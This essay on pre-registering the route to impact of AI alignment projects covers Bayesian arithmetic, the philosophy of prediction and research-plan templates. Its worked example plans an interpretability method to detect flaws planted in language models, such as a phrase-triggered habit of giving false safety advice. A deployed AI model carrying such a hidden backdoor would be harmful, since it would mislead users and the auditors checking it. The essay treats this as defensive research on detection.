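# Stating an alignment project's route to impact before the work begins

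## What is registered, and why the timing matters

Alignment research is technical work on making the goals and behaviour of highly capable AI systems compatible with human values, even when someone attacks the systems or they meet conditions unlike those in training. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats it as the core of AI safety, a broader field that also includes organisational processes and governance standards.

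Most people who do this research hope to lower the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. A paper or piece of software can only do that if somebody uses it, builds on it or decides something differently because of it. A project's *route to impact* is the chain of events by which its team expects the results to reduce risk, and each step in the chain is a *link*. For example, a team that builds a tool for detecting deception in language models might expect a developer to add the tool to its pre-release audits, find a model that misleads its evaluators, and hold that model back. This is a *direct route*, because the project's own output makes an AI system safer. An *indirect route* runs through something else, such as trained researchers, better understanding or changed norms. Two doctoral students on the same project might learn skills that they later use at a developer, or its results might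 convince a regulator that such audits are feasible. Funders and evaluators call a written route, together with its assumptions, a *theory of change*.

A *registered statement* is a dated description of a project's route to impact that a team writes before the work begins and stores so that any later change is visible. Some people propose that every alignment project have one, and that somebody compare the finished project with it. The idea is based on *preregistration*, in which scientists file their hypotheses and analysis plans before seeing the data.

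### Registering a hypothesis and registering a route

Researchers usually preregister what they expect an experiment to show. The team with the deception tool might register the claim that the tool will flag at least 90% of deceptive answers in a test set and fewer than 1% of honest ones. The team can find out within months whether the claim is true, and it controls nearly everything that affects the outcome. The route to impact concerns what the result will change in the world, which here means whether a developer adopts the tool, keeps it in the release audit once it becomes inconvenient, and acts on an alarm. Other people make those decisions, for reasons of cost and competition that don't belong in an analysis plan.

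Confirming the hypothesis therefore does not mean that the route to impact will succeed. The tool may perform exactly as the team predicted without any developer ever adopting it. It is also possible that the tool fails its test and a developer responds by no longer relying on similar tools, which could reduce risk more than a modest success would have.

The two kinds of registration also restrict different choices. An analysis plan prevents a team from choosing which comparison to report after seeing the data. But even a team that runs a faultless preregistered experiment can still decide several years later to claim whichever benefit looks best by then.

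### How many routes one field can claim

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Research nearly always leaves some trace, such as a citation in a policy document or a student who found a good job, and people who assess a finished project naturally look at those traces. But a useless project leaves them too, and the more kinds of benefit a reviewer accepts, the more likely it is that one will turn up.

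A single field can have many possible routes to impact. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects arguments Neel Nanda had heard for how interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, would reduce existential risk. He counts 19, or 22 if variants are listed separately. Several of the routes are direct. Researchers could check a trained model for misalignment before deployment, or look only for deception, which Nanda considers a much lower bar than a full audit. They could also build interpretability tools into the training process. Other routes are indirect. Concrete examples of misalignment might persuade sceptics or help to coordinate a slowdown, and regulators might write better rules if companies had tools for auditing their models. According to one entry, interpretability may not need a theory of impact, since it is hard to imagine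 a world in which understanding these systems does not help.

People who know the field well disagree about which of these routes matter. Nanda had a small discussion group rate the list, and its members gave the highest rating to the idea that interpretability speeds up other alignment research. Auditing a fully trained model was the most controversial of the highly rated entries. Nanda favoured it and doubted that tools could be used in training without optimisation pressure breaking them, while others in the group held the opposite view. Two of these researchers could have written quite different statements for the same project, and a reviewer would have had to look for different evidence for each.

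Looking back at his post, Nanda wrote that he sees value in keeping several theories of impact in view, instead of planning backwards from one detailed theory that could easily break. This seems like sensible advice for choosing research, but it has a drawback when judging the research later, and we can estimate how large that drawback is.

### The arithmetic of twenty routes

We round the number of routes up to 20 and assume that they are independent. We also assume that each has a 5% chance of looking successful even if the project contributed nothing, perhaps because a developer adopted a similar method for its own reasons. The chance that none of them looks successful is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of projects that contributed nothing would still have at least one apparent success to report.

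Suppose that one project in ten is useful, and that a useful project succeeds on its one registered route 40% of the time. A useless project appears to succeed on that route 5% of the time, so success is 8 times as likely for a useful project as for a useless one. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, or a probability of about 47% that a project that succeeds on its registered route is useful.

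A reviewer who learns only that *some* route succeeded has much weaker evidence. A useful project has its 40% chance of success on the route where it helps and the same 5% chance of succeeding by luck on each of the other 19, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.6 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 77%. For a useless project, that probability is 64%. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.2 to 1, which raises the 10% prior that the project is useful to about 12%.

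These rates are illustrative, and several assumptions lie behind them. The table gives the result when some of the assumptions change.

| What the reviewer learns | Chance if the project is useful | Chance if it is useless | Ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one registered route succeeded | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |
| The one registered route failed | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 7% |
| The registered route succeeded, but the team had only an even chance of naming the right one | 22.5% | 5% | 4.5 | 33% |
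| At least one of 20 routes succeeded | 77% | 64% | 1.2 | 12% |
| At least one of 5 routes succeeded | 51% | 23% | 2.3 | 20% |
| At least one of 20 succeeded, where a useful project helps on 5 of them | 96% | 64% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Three or more of 20 succeeded, where a useful project helps on 5 of them | 55% | 8% | 7.3 | 45% |

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Nanda warns that some of his entries overlap substantially, and a single event, such as a law that requires audits, could make several routes look successful at once. If 20 routes behave like 5 independent ones, a success on some route raises the prior to 20%. If all of them succeeded or failed together, a success that a reviewer picked out afterwards would be as informative as a registered one. If routes differ in how often they succeed by luck, a success picked out afterwards is less informative, because for any given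 average rate, the chance of at least one lucky success is lowest when the rates are equal.

The row for five routes also applies to a team that follows Nanda's advice, registers five routes and claims success if any of them works. Its success is still worth more than one found by searching through all 20, but much less than success on a single named route.

Assuming that a useful project can help on five of the 20 routes, rather than only one, changes little if the reviewer learns only that at least one route worked. Useless projects produce that result 64% of the time, so the ratio cannot exceed about 1.6 (100/64), however good the research. The number of successes is more informative. Under the same assumption, three or more successes out of 20 favour "useful" by about 7 to 1, almost as strongly as a hit on one registered route. A review after the fact can therefore be informative if the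 reviewer fixes the list of possible benefits without looking at the results and reports the misses along with the hits.

One weakness of registration is that it depends on foresight. A team that chose its route blindly from the 20 would obtain a ratio of only 1.35. A loosely worded statement also weakens the evidence. If a useless project would satisfy it 20% of the time, success raises the prior to 18% rather than 47%. A miss on the registered route is only mild evidence against a project, because under these assumptions a useful project misses 60% of the time.

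### Prediction and accommodation

The calculation touches on a question that philosophers of science have disputed since the 1840s, whether data support a hypothesis more strongly when it predicts them than when it accommodates them. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) says that a hypothesis *accommodates* data if its author designed it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without that design. For a finished project, the hypothesis is "this project reduced risk by this route" and the data are whatever traces the project left.

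William Whewell thought that successful predictions carry special weight. John Stuart Mill replied that they impress the ignorant and should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes how he explained the popularity of Whewell's view. Someone who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually has reasons for it, and those reasons, added to the later evidence, make the hypothesis credible. A guess gains no credibility from having come first. On this view, a registered statement is valuable only for the reasons it contains, not for its date. A reviewer who already knew the reasoning behind all 20 routes, and how each had turned out, could ignore the date.

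The arithmetic is consistent with Keynes. The ratio is 8 to 1 because only one of the 20 routes counts, and it would be the same if an honest reviewer had picked that route at random last week. The date matters because it lets a stranger confirm that nobody chose the route because of its result.

Deborah Mayo's work on severe tests (also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) helps show when registration matters. A claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. One of her examples is a study that compared many infant training experiences with later personality traits. With so many comparisons, some high correlations were likely to appear by chance, so picking them out afterwards did not test them severely. But Mayo also points out that a claim can be drawn directly from the data and still be secure. If someone computes a class's average test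 score from the students' scores, the claim is built to fit the data, but it could hardly fit if it were false. An account of impact can be secure in the same way. If a developer's engineers have records showing that they adopted a method because of a certain paper, and that the method then caught a dangerous fault, the case for the paper's impact is strong whether or not anyone predicted it. Registration should matter most where causes are hard to trace, which is probably true of most routes that run through norms or culture.

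John Worrall's account in the same debate applies to a common way of reviewing research. Physicists used the pattern of light and dark fringes from a sodium lamp to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The fringes support the claim that light is a wave with this wavelength only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, a reviewer may assume that a project did some good and use the traces it left to work out where. Those traces provide very little evidence about whether the project did any good at all, which is the question a funder needs to settle.

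Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, rejects a seemingly decisive argument for favouring prediction, which he illustrates with his sons. One shoots an arrow and hits a bull's-eye. The other shoots at a blank barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the arrow. Only the first deserves credit for archery. Lipton objects that the argument confuses the theory with the theorist. Different data would have refuted the theory whether it was proposed before or after the data were known, and the only difference is that the scientist who made the prediction risked embarrassment.

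Lipton finds two other arguments more promising. The first is that scientists can choose which predictions to test, and so can pick those that would give the strongest support, whereas with existing data they must take what is there. A team that writes its statement in advance can likewise name events that an outsider will be able to check. The second is that scientists who already know a result may fudge, perhaps without noticing, by adding an awkward piece to the theory so that it fits one more fact. They have no reason to do this before they know the result. Lipton compares this with a double-blind drug trial, in which the doctor's ignorance makes the doctor's judgement more reliable. In an account of impact, the awkward piece might be a conversation at a workshop that supposedly led from a paper to a company's policy. The conversation may have had that effect, but few teams would have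 written that link down beforehand.

Lipton's objection to the archery argument may have less force here than in physics, because funders care about the theorist. They have to decide whom to support next, so they want to know who predicts well. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and forecasts heads for the next toss. Another calls all 99 correctly in advance and also forecasts heads. Almost everyone trusts the second person more, since 99 correct calls are strong evidence of a reliable method. Marc Lange points out that if the 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails, both people's forecasts for the next toss seem about equally good, because the pattern is obvious. Similarly, a series of registered routes that came true would be evidence that a team can tell which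 work will matter, but the evidence would be weaker if the routes were obvious, as when a developer commissions a tool for its own audits.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) take a more moderate position in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means matching a theory so closely to the data that it captures noise as well as the underlying pattern. In their example, two scientists have the same data. Penny formed her theory on part of the data and predicted the rest, while Annie had seen all of it before she began. If a judge can inspect both theories and compare how each balances fit against simplicity, how the scientists arrived at them is irrelevant. If the judge cannot, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to do better in future. The reviewer of an alignment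 project is usually closer to the second case, because no standard score exists for how strained an account of impact is, and outsiders seldom learn how many accounts a team tried first. A team could also meet the concern without registering anything, by publishing every route it considered and the outcome of each, but readers would have to trust that the list was complete.

Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage too. When data come before the hypothesis, nobody can have manipulated or fabricated them to make that hypothesis look good. Manipulation is a real concern for registered statements, because a team that has promised that a developer will cite its method by a certain date has a motive to lobby for the citation. A citation obtained by lobbying is poor evidence that the method is useful. If a reviewer finds a use of the method that nobody had promised, they can at least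 be confident that the team did not arrange it for the sake of its statement. Dellsén considers the two advantages compatible, which suggests having someone outside the team verify the registered events and also look for benefits that the statement left out.

On this definition, prediction differs from accommodation in whether the theory was designed to fit the result, not in when the result became known. Astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but philosophers often count it as a prediction of general relativity because it seems to have played no part in building the theory. A team that wrote its statement halfway through a project could likewise claim to have made a prediction if it had not drawn on any results, but outsiders could not check whether it had. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who passes off a result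 already in hand as a prediction, and they quote the view that this is dishonesty "akin to fabricating experimental results". A dated document that nobody can quietly alter makes that deception much harder.

### How far the practice exists

Alignment researchers often think about routes to impact, and some funders ask applicants to describe one. The works closest to the practice described here don't go as far as writing a statement in advance and returning to it when the project ends. Nanda says his list took him between one and three hours, and he meant it as a starting point for discussion. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023) grew out of a session on theories of impact at a summer 2023 workshop, where researchers interested in interpretability worked through their aims and reasons as an exercise, not to create a register.

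Navaie comes closer, with a code of eight principles for safety and alignment research. He asks for a preregistration or an analysis plan when an empirical claim is going to steer research agendas. For exploratory work, he asks only that researchers label their conjectures, list their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Authors who preregister under the code register their hypothesis and analysis. Navaie's own pilot study suggests that the field is used to little checking of any kind. He examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small and he coded it alone, and by his own confidence interval the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. The code's eighth principle, on decision relevance, somewhat resembles a route to impact,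 because authors who follow it name the institutional decision their claims bear on and the conditions under which a reader should rely on them. But the scoring applies to the finished paper, so an author can add all of this on the day of submission, when the results are already known.

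## Writing a statement that can be checked later

A stranger should be able to pick up a registered statement several years later and judge the project by it, without the team's help. To write one, a team works through seven steps:

1. Name the failure of AI systems that the project addresses.
2. Write the links from the project's result to reduced risk.
3. Say who must act at each link.
4. List the assumptions about AI development that the route depends on.
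5. Give each link an *observable*, which is something an outsider could check, by a stated date, to see whether the link held.
6. Name the baseline that the project has to beat.
7. Say what result would end the project.

Four existing templates cover parts of this list, although their designers mostly had other purposes, such as choosing what to fund or training new researchers.

### What existing templates ask for

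The oldest list of questions comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency. George Heilmeier, who ran it from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for assessing any proposed research programme, and DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* still lists them. The first seven cover what the researchers are trying to do (in words free of jargon), how people do it today, what is new in the approach, who would care if it succeeded, the risks, the cost and the time needed. The eighth asks for the mid-term and final "exams" that would show whether the programme is succeeding. ARPA-H (2024), the US government's health research agency, added a question about cost, accessibility and user experience, to make sure that everyone has access to the result. This question covers a later step in the route to impact, because a treatment can cure patients in a trial and still not help people if nobody can afford it.

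AI Safety Camp is a programme in which research leads recruit small teams for fixed-term projects. The camp asks in its proposal template how the project would help reduce risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and how AGI and society would have to work for the plan to make sense. It also asks for a first step, a backup plan, and the most and least ambitious versions of the project. A separate section covers ways the project could leave the world worse off, excluding ordinary setbacks. The camp posts the final plans of accepted projects on its website for potential team members to read, so these plans are fairly close to prior registration. But the theory of change is only a suggested topic for authors who are unsure what to write.

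Every participant in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has to write a research plan. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) sets a length of about two to five pages and estimates that the plan takes five to eight hours to write. Graders give up to 20 points for the threat model (an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe), 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned activities and outputs.

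*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers an "x-risk sheet" of 15 questions about how a piece of research affects existential risk. Seven need a written answer, and the rest need only a tick. The sheet separates direct effects on a hazard from diffuse effects, which work through contributing factors such as safety culture or the cost of safety features. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed it for analysing research papers and fill it in for five as examples. A team could answer the same questions before starting a project, but authors who fill in the sheet for a paper already know their results, so that use is not prior registration.

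| Step | AI Safety Camp | MATS | Hendrycks and Mazeika | DARPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure addressed | Risk from AGI in general | A plausible threat model or risk factor | Main hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes | What the programme is trying to do |
| Links | How success would reduce risk | How the activities would affect the threat model | Direct and diffuse effects, separately | What difference success would make |
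| Who must act | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Who cares |
| Assumptions | How AGI and society would have to work | Key assumptions and unknowns | Boxes for fragile results, reliance on experts, competitive pressure | Why the approach should succeed |
| Observables and dates | The output at the end of the project | Specific outputs with a timeline | Not asked | Mid-term and final exams, total time |
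| Baseline | Not asked | How neglected the work is | Gains in safety against gains in general capabilities | Current practice and its limits |
| Result that would end the project | A backup plan instead | Plans to mitigate failures | What would change the authors' minds (optional) | Only what the mid-term exam implies |
| Possible harm | Separate section | Dual use and hazardous information | A way the work could hasten capabilities or existential risk | The risks |

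The three AI templates are weakest in the middle of the table. None has a place to name who must act on the result, and only the research outputs get a deadline. The MATS rubric, for example, requires activities and outputs to be specific, measurable and time-bounded, but its criteria for the theory of change are whether the mechanism seems reasonable and the author is open about assumptions. A plan could score close to full marks even if a reviewer could later check only whether a paper appeared. The grading scale in MATS's *Scholar Symposium Talk* (2023) has a similar gap. It reserves the top grade for a talk with a "comprehensive" theory of change and gives a middling one if the theory is incomplete or only briefly mentioned, though a long account of impact can be just as hard to check as a short one.

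MATS has some data on how well researchers complete such a form. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that ten former participants graded that cohort's research plans and gave a median score of 76 out of 100. The median was 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for each of the other two parts. They conclude that most participants can formulate and present a research plan. However, the plans were due halfway through the ten-week research phase, so participants could already draw on several weeks of work.

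It is less clear what a good grade predicts. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, part of a wider analysis of selection (MATS, May 2026), compares plan grades with mentors' ratings in three later cohorts. The rank correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The grades' correlations with whether participants later published were between −0.03 and 0.08. Each comparison covers only 72 to 100 people, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.23 runs from about 0 to 0.44, and the apparent decline across cohorts could easily be chance. Neither mentors' ratings nor publications show whether a route to impact held, so these figures are no argument against writing one. MATS recommends keeping the plans because they make participants think, and relying on mentors to judge how well someone did.

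### Choosing a failure and a route

An invented project illustrates the choices at each step. Three researchers plan to spend nine months on an interpretability method for finding hidden flaws in language models. A colleague outside the team trains the test models and plants a flaw in half of them, such as a habit of giving false safety advice whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The team uses the method to examine each model's internals and then has to say which models have a flaw. The researchers hope developers will later use the method to find flaws that nobody planted.

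The first step is to name the failure. "Misaligned AI" is too broad, because nearly any result in the field bears on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight more specific possibilities, including deception, power-seeking and systems that exploit a faulty measure of what people want. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, divide the risk partly by how a dangerous system comes into use. Its developers may not recognise that it is misaligned, they may deploy it involuntarily, or they may deploy it on purpose. This distinction matters a lot for the invented project, because a better detector helps a developer who doesn't know about a flaw but does little to stop one who knows and releases the model anyway. The team therefore writes that the failure is a developer releasing a model with a hidden harmful behaviour because the developer's tests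 did not reveal it.

A team that names a narrow failure may pick one that turns out not to matter. A concrete scenario makes this easier to judge in advance. Critch and Krueger give one for each of the 29 research directions they discuss, and teams filling out the x-risk sheet are asked to describe a future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. If the team can't describe any situation in which a hidden flaw of this kind would do severe harm, it probably needs to choose a different failure or project.

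The second step is to write the links. The invented project has four:

1. The method works on the test models.
2. It beats a simple baseline.
3. A developer uses it in a release audit within 18 months of the statement.
4. It changes a release decision.

The team could add other routes, such as regulators citing the method or the students involved becoming alignment researchers. Nanda's advice to keep several routes in mind supports this, but each extra route makes a success weaker evidence. A reasonable compromise is to name one main route and at most two others, write separate links for each, and have the reviewer report on all of them, whatever happened.

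Hendrycks and Mazeika raise a more basic objection to such chains. Accidents in complex systems usually have several causes that feed back on each other, so tracing a single line back from an accident leaves many of them out. Requiring every researcher to show a direct link to a particular failure would therefore exclude work on factors such as safety culture, the resources of safety teams or competitive pressure. This is a good argument against accepting only direct routes, but a weaker one against naming events, because an outsider can often check whether a contributing factor changed even if nobody can trace its effect on a particular accident. If the team expects its method to make audits cheaper, the statement can give the current cost and the cost it expects in two years. The claim that cheaper audits reduce risk would still be an argument for readers to judge.

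The team also has to decide where the route ends. The release decision is a sensible place to stop because it is the last event in this route that an outsider could observe. If the route stops earlier, at the second link, the researchers will know within nine months whether they succeeded but will have learned little about risk, and nobody can ever check a route that ends with a catastrophe that did not happen. The claim that the model would have caused severe harm if released also belongs in the statement, marked as something the review will not test.

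Some teams will want a much longer route to impact. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. If that is right, research done long before the most dangerous systems exist could matter more than a late addition to an audit. A team that relies on this argument can still look for a nearer event, such as a design decision due in the next two years.

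### Who must act, and what has to be true

The first two links depend almost entirely on the team and the colleague who plants the flaws. The later links depend on other people. The head of pre-release testing at a developer has to make time in the audit for the method, someone has to give the auditors access to the model's internals, and engineers have to adapt the method to a much larger model. At the fourth link, an executive has to accept a delay or some other setback because of what the audit found.

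The statement can name people or roles. A role is more durable, because the current head of testing may have left by 2028, but a person can answer questions now. Before the work begins, the team could describe the method to the head of testing at one or two developers and ask what result would persuade them to use it and how much time they would have to run it. The team might learn, for example, that an audit lasts five days when the planned method needs three weeks. The team can include the dated answers in the statement.

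In the fourth step, the team should list the assumptions whose failure would break a link, and say which link each would break. For the invented project, the most important assumption is that planted flaws resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training. If they don't, the method could pass every test in the first nine months and still find nothing in a real audit. The route also requires that in 2028 developers still audit models before release, auditors can look inside those models, and no other tool has made the method redundant.

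Four of the tick-boxes on the x-risk sheet are useful here because each tick points to an assumption that the team should write down. One is for findings that have not been demonstrated on leading-edge tasks or models, and the invented project would have to tick it. Another is for approaches that depend strongly on expert supervision or human reliability, which this one does if a specialist has to interpret every result. The other two are for tasks that people will always do about as well as any machine could, and for approaches that conflict with capabilities or economic value. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer decides whether a piece of work matters for existential risk.

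A list like this helps a reviewer tell a bad method from a change in circumstances. If developers stop giving auditors access to model internals in 2027, the third link fails for reasons that have little to do with the team's work. The reviewer should still record a failure, since the risk did not fall by this route, but the lesson for the next project would be quite different than if the method had been bad.

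### Observables and dates

Two strangers who read the statement and look at the same evidence should agree on whether it came true. "A developer uses the method" is too vague, because they could disagree about whether it covers an engineer who tries the code for an afternoon or a company that mentions the paper in a blog post. The team has to say which developers count, who has to run the method, on what kind of model, and what document would prove it.

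Public evidence is the easiest to check, but companies leave a lot out of their safety reports. A signed letter to the funder could cover confidential work, but everyone else would have to trust the funder. The team can accept either kind of evidence, as long as it says which at the start.

Without a date, the statement can't fail, because the team can always say that developers haven't adopted the method yet. An early date gives a quick answer and leaves less time for the assumptions to go wrong, while a late one gives slow organisations time to act. The 18-month deadline in the third link falls nine months after the research ends, which is a short time for a company to adopt a new tool. If a developer first uses the method in month 20, the link has failed, and the reviewer can note the late success separately.

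The fourth link can't be tested if the developer audits a model with no hidden flaw, because the method has no chance to change the decision. The statement should therefore let the reviewer answer "untested" as well as yes or no. It should also not count the method as successful if it raises a false alarm that delays a release without reducing risk, or if it flags a problem that another test had already found. So the team requires that the method found the flaw first and that further tests confirmed it.

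The statement also needs observable signs of harm. AI Safety Camp gives harm its own section, as do Critch and Krueger, who stress that they are describing what might happen and should be avoided, not predicting it. An obvious danger of the invented project is false reassurance, so the team could write that the project will have done harm if a developer cites a clean result from the method as a reason to skip another test.

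Once the links have observables and dates, the team can attach a probability to each.

### The baseline and the stopping result

Answering Heilmeier's second question, about current practice and its limits, means choosing a baseline. For the invented project, a simple baseline is to ask each model many questions and read the answers. If this finds as many flaws as the new method, the new method isn't needed. For a fair comparison, both approaches get the same computing budget and limit on false alarms. A weaker baseline would make the team's result look better, but a developer will compare the method with whatever its own auditors already use.

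Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers report the effect on general capabilities next to the effect on safety, and show that safety improved more than it would have by default. More capable models often do better on safety measures too, so a team can improve a safety score just by making a model more capable. In their example, models that classify images more accurately also tend to be better at anomaly detection, the task of noticing unusual inputs.

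The team must also say how large a lead counts as beating the baseline. Suppose the method and the questions each find 60% of the flaws, and their successes are independent. With 20 flawed models, the method would still find more flaws than the questions 44% of the time. Requiring a lead of at least five models cuts this to 7%. But a method that finds 80% of flaws, against 55% for the questions, would then miss the target 43% of the time. With 60 flawed models and a required lead of 12, the method that is no better than the questions would pass about 2% of the time, and the better method would fail about 24% of the time. The team can use this calculation to decide whether the lower error rates justify the cost of training more test models.

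The final step is to write down what would make the team stop. None of the four templates explicitly requires this. AI Safety Camp asks for a backup plan and MATS asks for plans to mitigate failures, both of which help a team carry on. That is often sensible, since a project that switches to a better idea may do more good than one that ends. But a team with a backup for every disappointment may never learn that its original route was wrong.

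The invented project has a pilot test on 20 flawed models after four months, and the team will stop if the method finds no more flaws than the baseline questions do. On the same assumptions as before, this rule would end 56% of projects whose method is no better than the baseline, and 6% of those whose method finds 80% of flaws when the baseline finds 55%. A stricter rule, requiring the method to find at least three more flaws than the baseline, would end 79% of the first group but also 19% of the second. Which rule is better depends mainly on what else the researchers could do with the remaining five months.

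Events outside the project can also be a reason to stop. If a developer releases a better tool for the same purpose in the project's second month, the route to impact loses most of its value, even if the research is going well.

### A vague version and a checkable one

The table compares an ordinary description of the invented project with a statement that follows the seven steps. The team dates its statement 1 January 2027.

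| Part of the statement | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Misaligned AI | A developer releases a model with a hidden harmful behaviour because its tests did not reveal it |
| Link 1 | The method finds hidden flaws | By 30 September 2027, it flags at least 45 of 60 flawed test models and at most 3 of 60 clean ones; a colleague outside the team plants the flaws and keeps the answers |
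| Link 2 | It improves on existing methods | By the same date, it flags at least 12 more flawed models than a set of questions does, with the same computing budget and limit on false alarms |
| Link 3 | Developers can use it to audit their models | By 30 June 2028, one of five named developers, or an auditor it hired, runs the method on a model before release, and a published safety report or a signed letter to the funder confirms this |
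| Link 4 | AI releases become safer | By 31 December 2028, the developer confirms that it delayed, retrained or restricted a model because of a flaw that the method found first and further tests confirmed |
| Who must act | The AI safety community | The head of pre-release testing at link 3; the executive who approves releases at link 4 |
| Assumptions | Interpretability keeps up with progress in AI | Planted flaws resemble natural ones; developers still audit models in 2028 and let auditors look inside them; an audit lasts at least five days |
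| Stopping result | The team will adapt its plans as it learns | By 30 April 2027, the method finds no more flaws than the questions do in 20 flawed pilot models |

A workshop paper and a friendly remark from someone at a developer would satisfy most of the vague version, even though it isn't false and may describe the researchers' beliefs well. Any link in the checkable version can fail, and the reviewer will be able to identify which one did.

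Before work begins, a specific statement also reveals more about the plan than a vague one does. A funder might notice, for instance, that the team has only nine months to persuade a developer, and ask whether anyone has spoken to one.

### Making indirect routes checkable

Indirect routes are harder to write down. Phrases like "builds the field" and "improves understanding" are common because they are nearly always true to some degree. A writer can avoid this vagueness by asking what somebody would do differently if the phrase were true of this particular project.

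| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The project builds the field. | Two students with no earlier alignment publication work on the project. By 30 June 2029, at least one of them has a paid job that consists mostly of alignment research. The team records what the two best applicants it turned down are doing on the same date. |
| The project improves understanding of hidden flaws. | Researchers disagree about whether planted and natural flaws leave similar traces inside a model. Ten named researchers outside the team give their view before the work starts and again three months after publication. At least three change their view, and at least one starts or drops a project and gives the result as the reason. |
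| The method will be ready if a crisis comes. | Each January until 2030, someone outside the team gets the method running on a recent open model within two days. If a regulator investigates a hidden flaw in a released model during that time, its report discusses the method. |

A field-building claim depends mostly on the comparison with rejected applicants, because ambitious students who apply to an alignment project may well enter the field without it. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed MATS participants about what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% named alignment research with one. Counting everyone who later worked on alignment would therefore include some people who would have done so without the programme. Two students and two rejected applicants are far too few for a statistical conclusion, but their later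 careers can show whether the team's account is plausible.

Participants' own ratings are a weaker observable. In the same survey, participants rated their theory of change and their grasp of AI risk on a ten-point scale. The average rose by 1.25 points during the programme, but there was no comparison group. Rocket and colleagues suggest that some ratings fell because participants realised how incomplete their earlier understanding had been, so a lower rating can be a sign of learning.

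The wording for "improves understanding" leaves open which answer the research will give. If planted and natural flaws turn out to be very different, a group that relies on planted ones may drop its project, which could be as valuable as a confirmation. Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise count discovering a dead end among the ways research can influence a field. The team commits only to the claim that the answer will matter to people who are choosing what to work on. It is important to ask them beforehand, because after publication many will feel that they knew the answer all along.

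The third row is based on a route that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe, in which researchers prepare tools and ideas for a crisis. They quote Milton Friedman's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". A team can't promise a crisis, so its statement has to be conditional, and the reviewer may well have to record the last link as untested. The annual check is useful in the meantime because research code often stops working within a year or two if nobody maintains it, and a method that no outsider can run won't be much help in an emergency.

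## Running a pre-mortem on the route to impact

A team has trouble seeing what is wrong with a statement it has drafted. Colleagues who notice problems often don't mention them, even when asked. The psychologist Gary Klein demonstrated this in a 2022 class that McDermott (2023) attended. He gave the audience time to read the workshop agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands went up right away, including McDermott's. People had noticed several things that could have made the class harder to understand.

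Klein's solution is the *pre-mortem*, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down why. Because everyone is asked to find flaws, pointing one out no longer looks disloyal.

### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets out the basic steps. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout drawn from an earlier book of his, adds timings and a follow-up:

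1. The team meets for about an hour, after a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In the handout, the leader looks into a crystal ball that shows the disaster but is too cheap to show the cause.
3. Each person spends three minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally be too polite or too cautious to mention.
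4. Each person reads out one new reason, starting with the project manager, and somebody records it where everyone can see. The team keeps going round until all the lists are empty.
5. The project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The team deals with the two or three worst problems first and holds another meeting about the rest.
6. The team rereads the list every three or four months to help it notice trouble early.

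A pre-mortem differs from an ordinary discussion of risks because it starts with an announcement that the project has failed. Klein thinks that people who ask what *might* go wrong still assume the plan will work, and that this assumption limits what they come up with.

Two of Klein's examples are relevant to research teams. In one, a project was producing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field, where users needed quick results. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In the other example, an executive imagined that a research project had failed because there wasn't enough time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints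 in the 90-minute kickoff meeting. In both cases the research could have gone perfectly and still been useless to the people it was for. Klein picked these examples, though, so we can't tell from them how many sessions turn up nothing.

### A failure that looks like success

A pre-mortem on an alignment project's route to impact needs to address the case where the paper was published and people liked it, but nothing about AI risk changed. If the project's leader announces only that there was a disaster, the team will probably think of broken code, lost funding or a colleague who quit, which are reasons a paper might never appear.

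In the invented project on hidden flaws, the leader could ask the team to imagine that it is January 2029. The paper has won a prize and other researchers cite it every week, but no developer has changed any decision because of it. The team then has to explain why. The leader may have to insist that this is a failure, since it would be a great success for an academic career.

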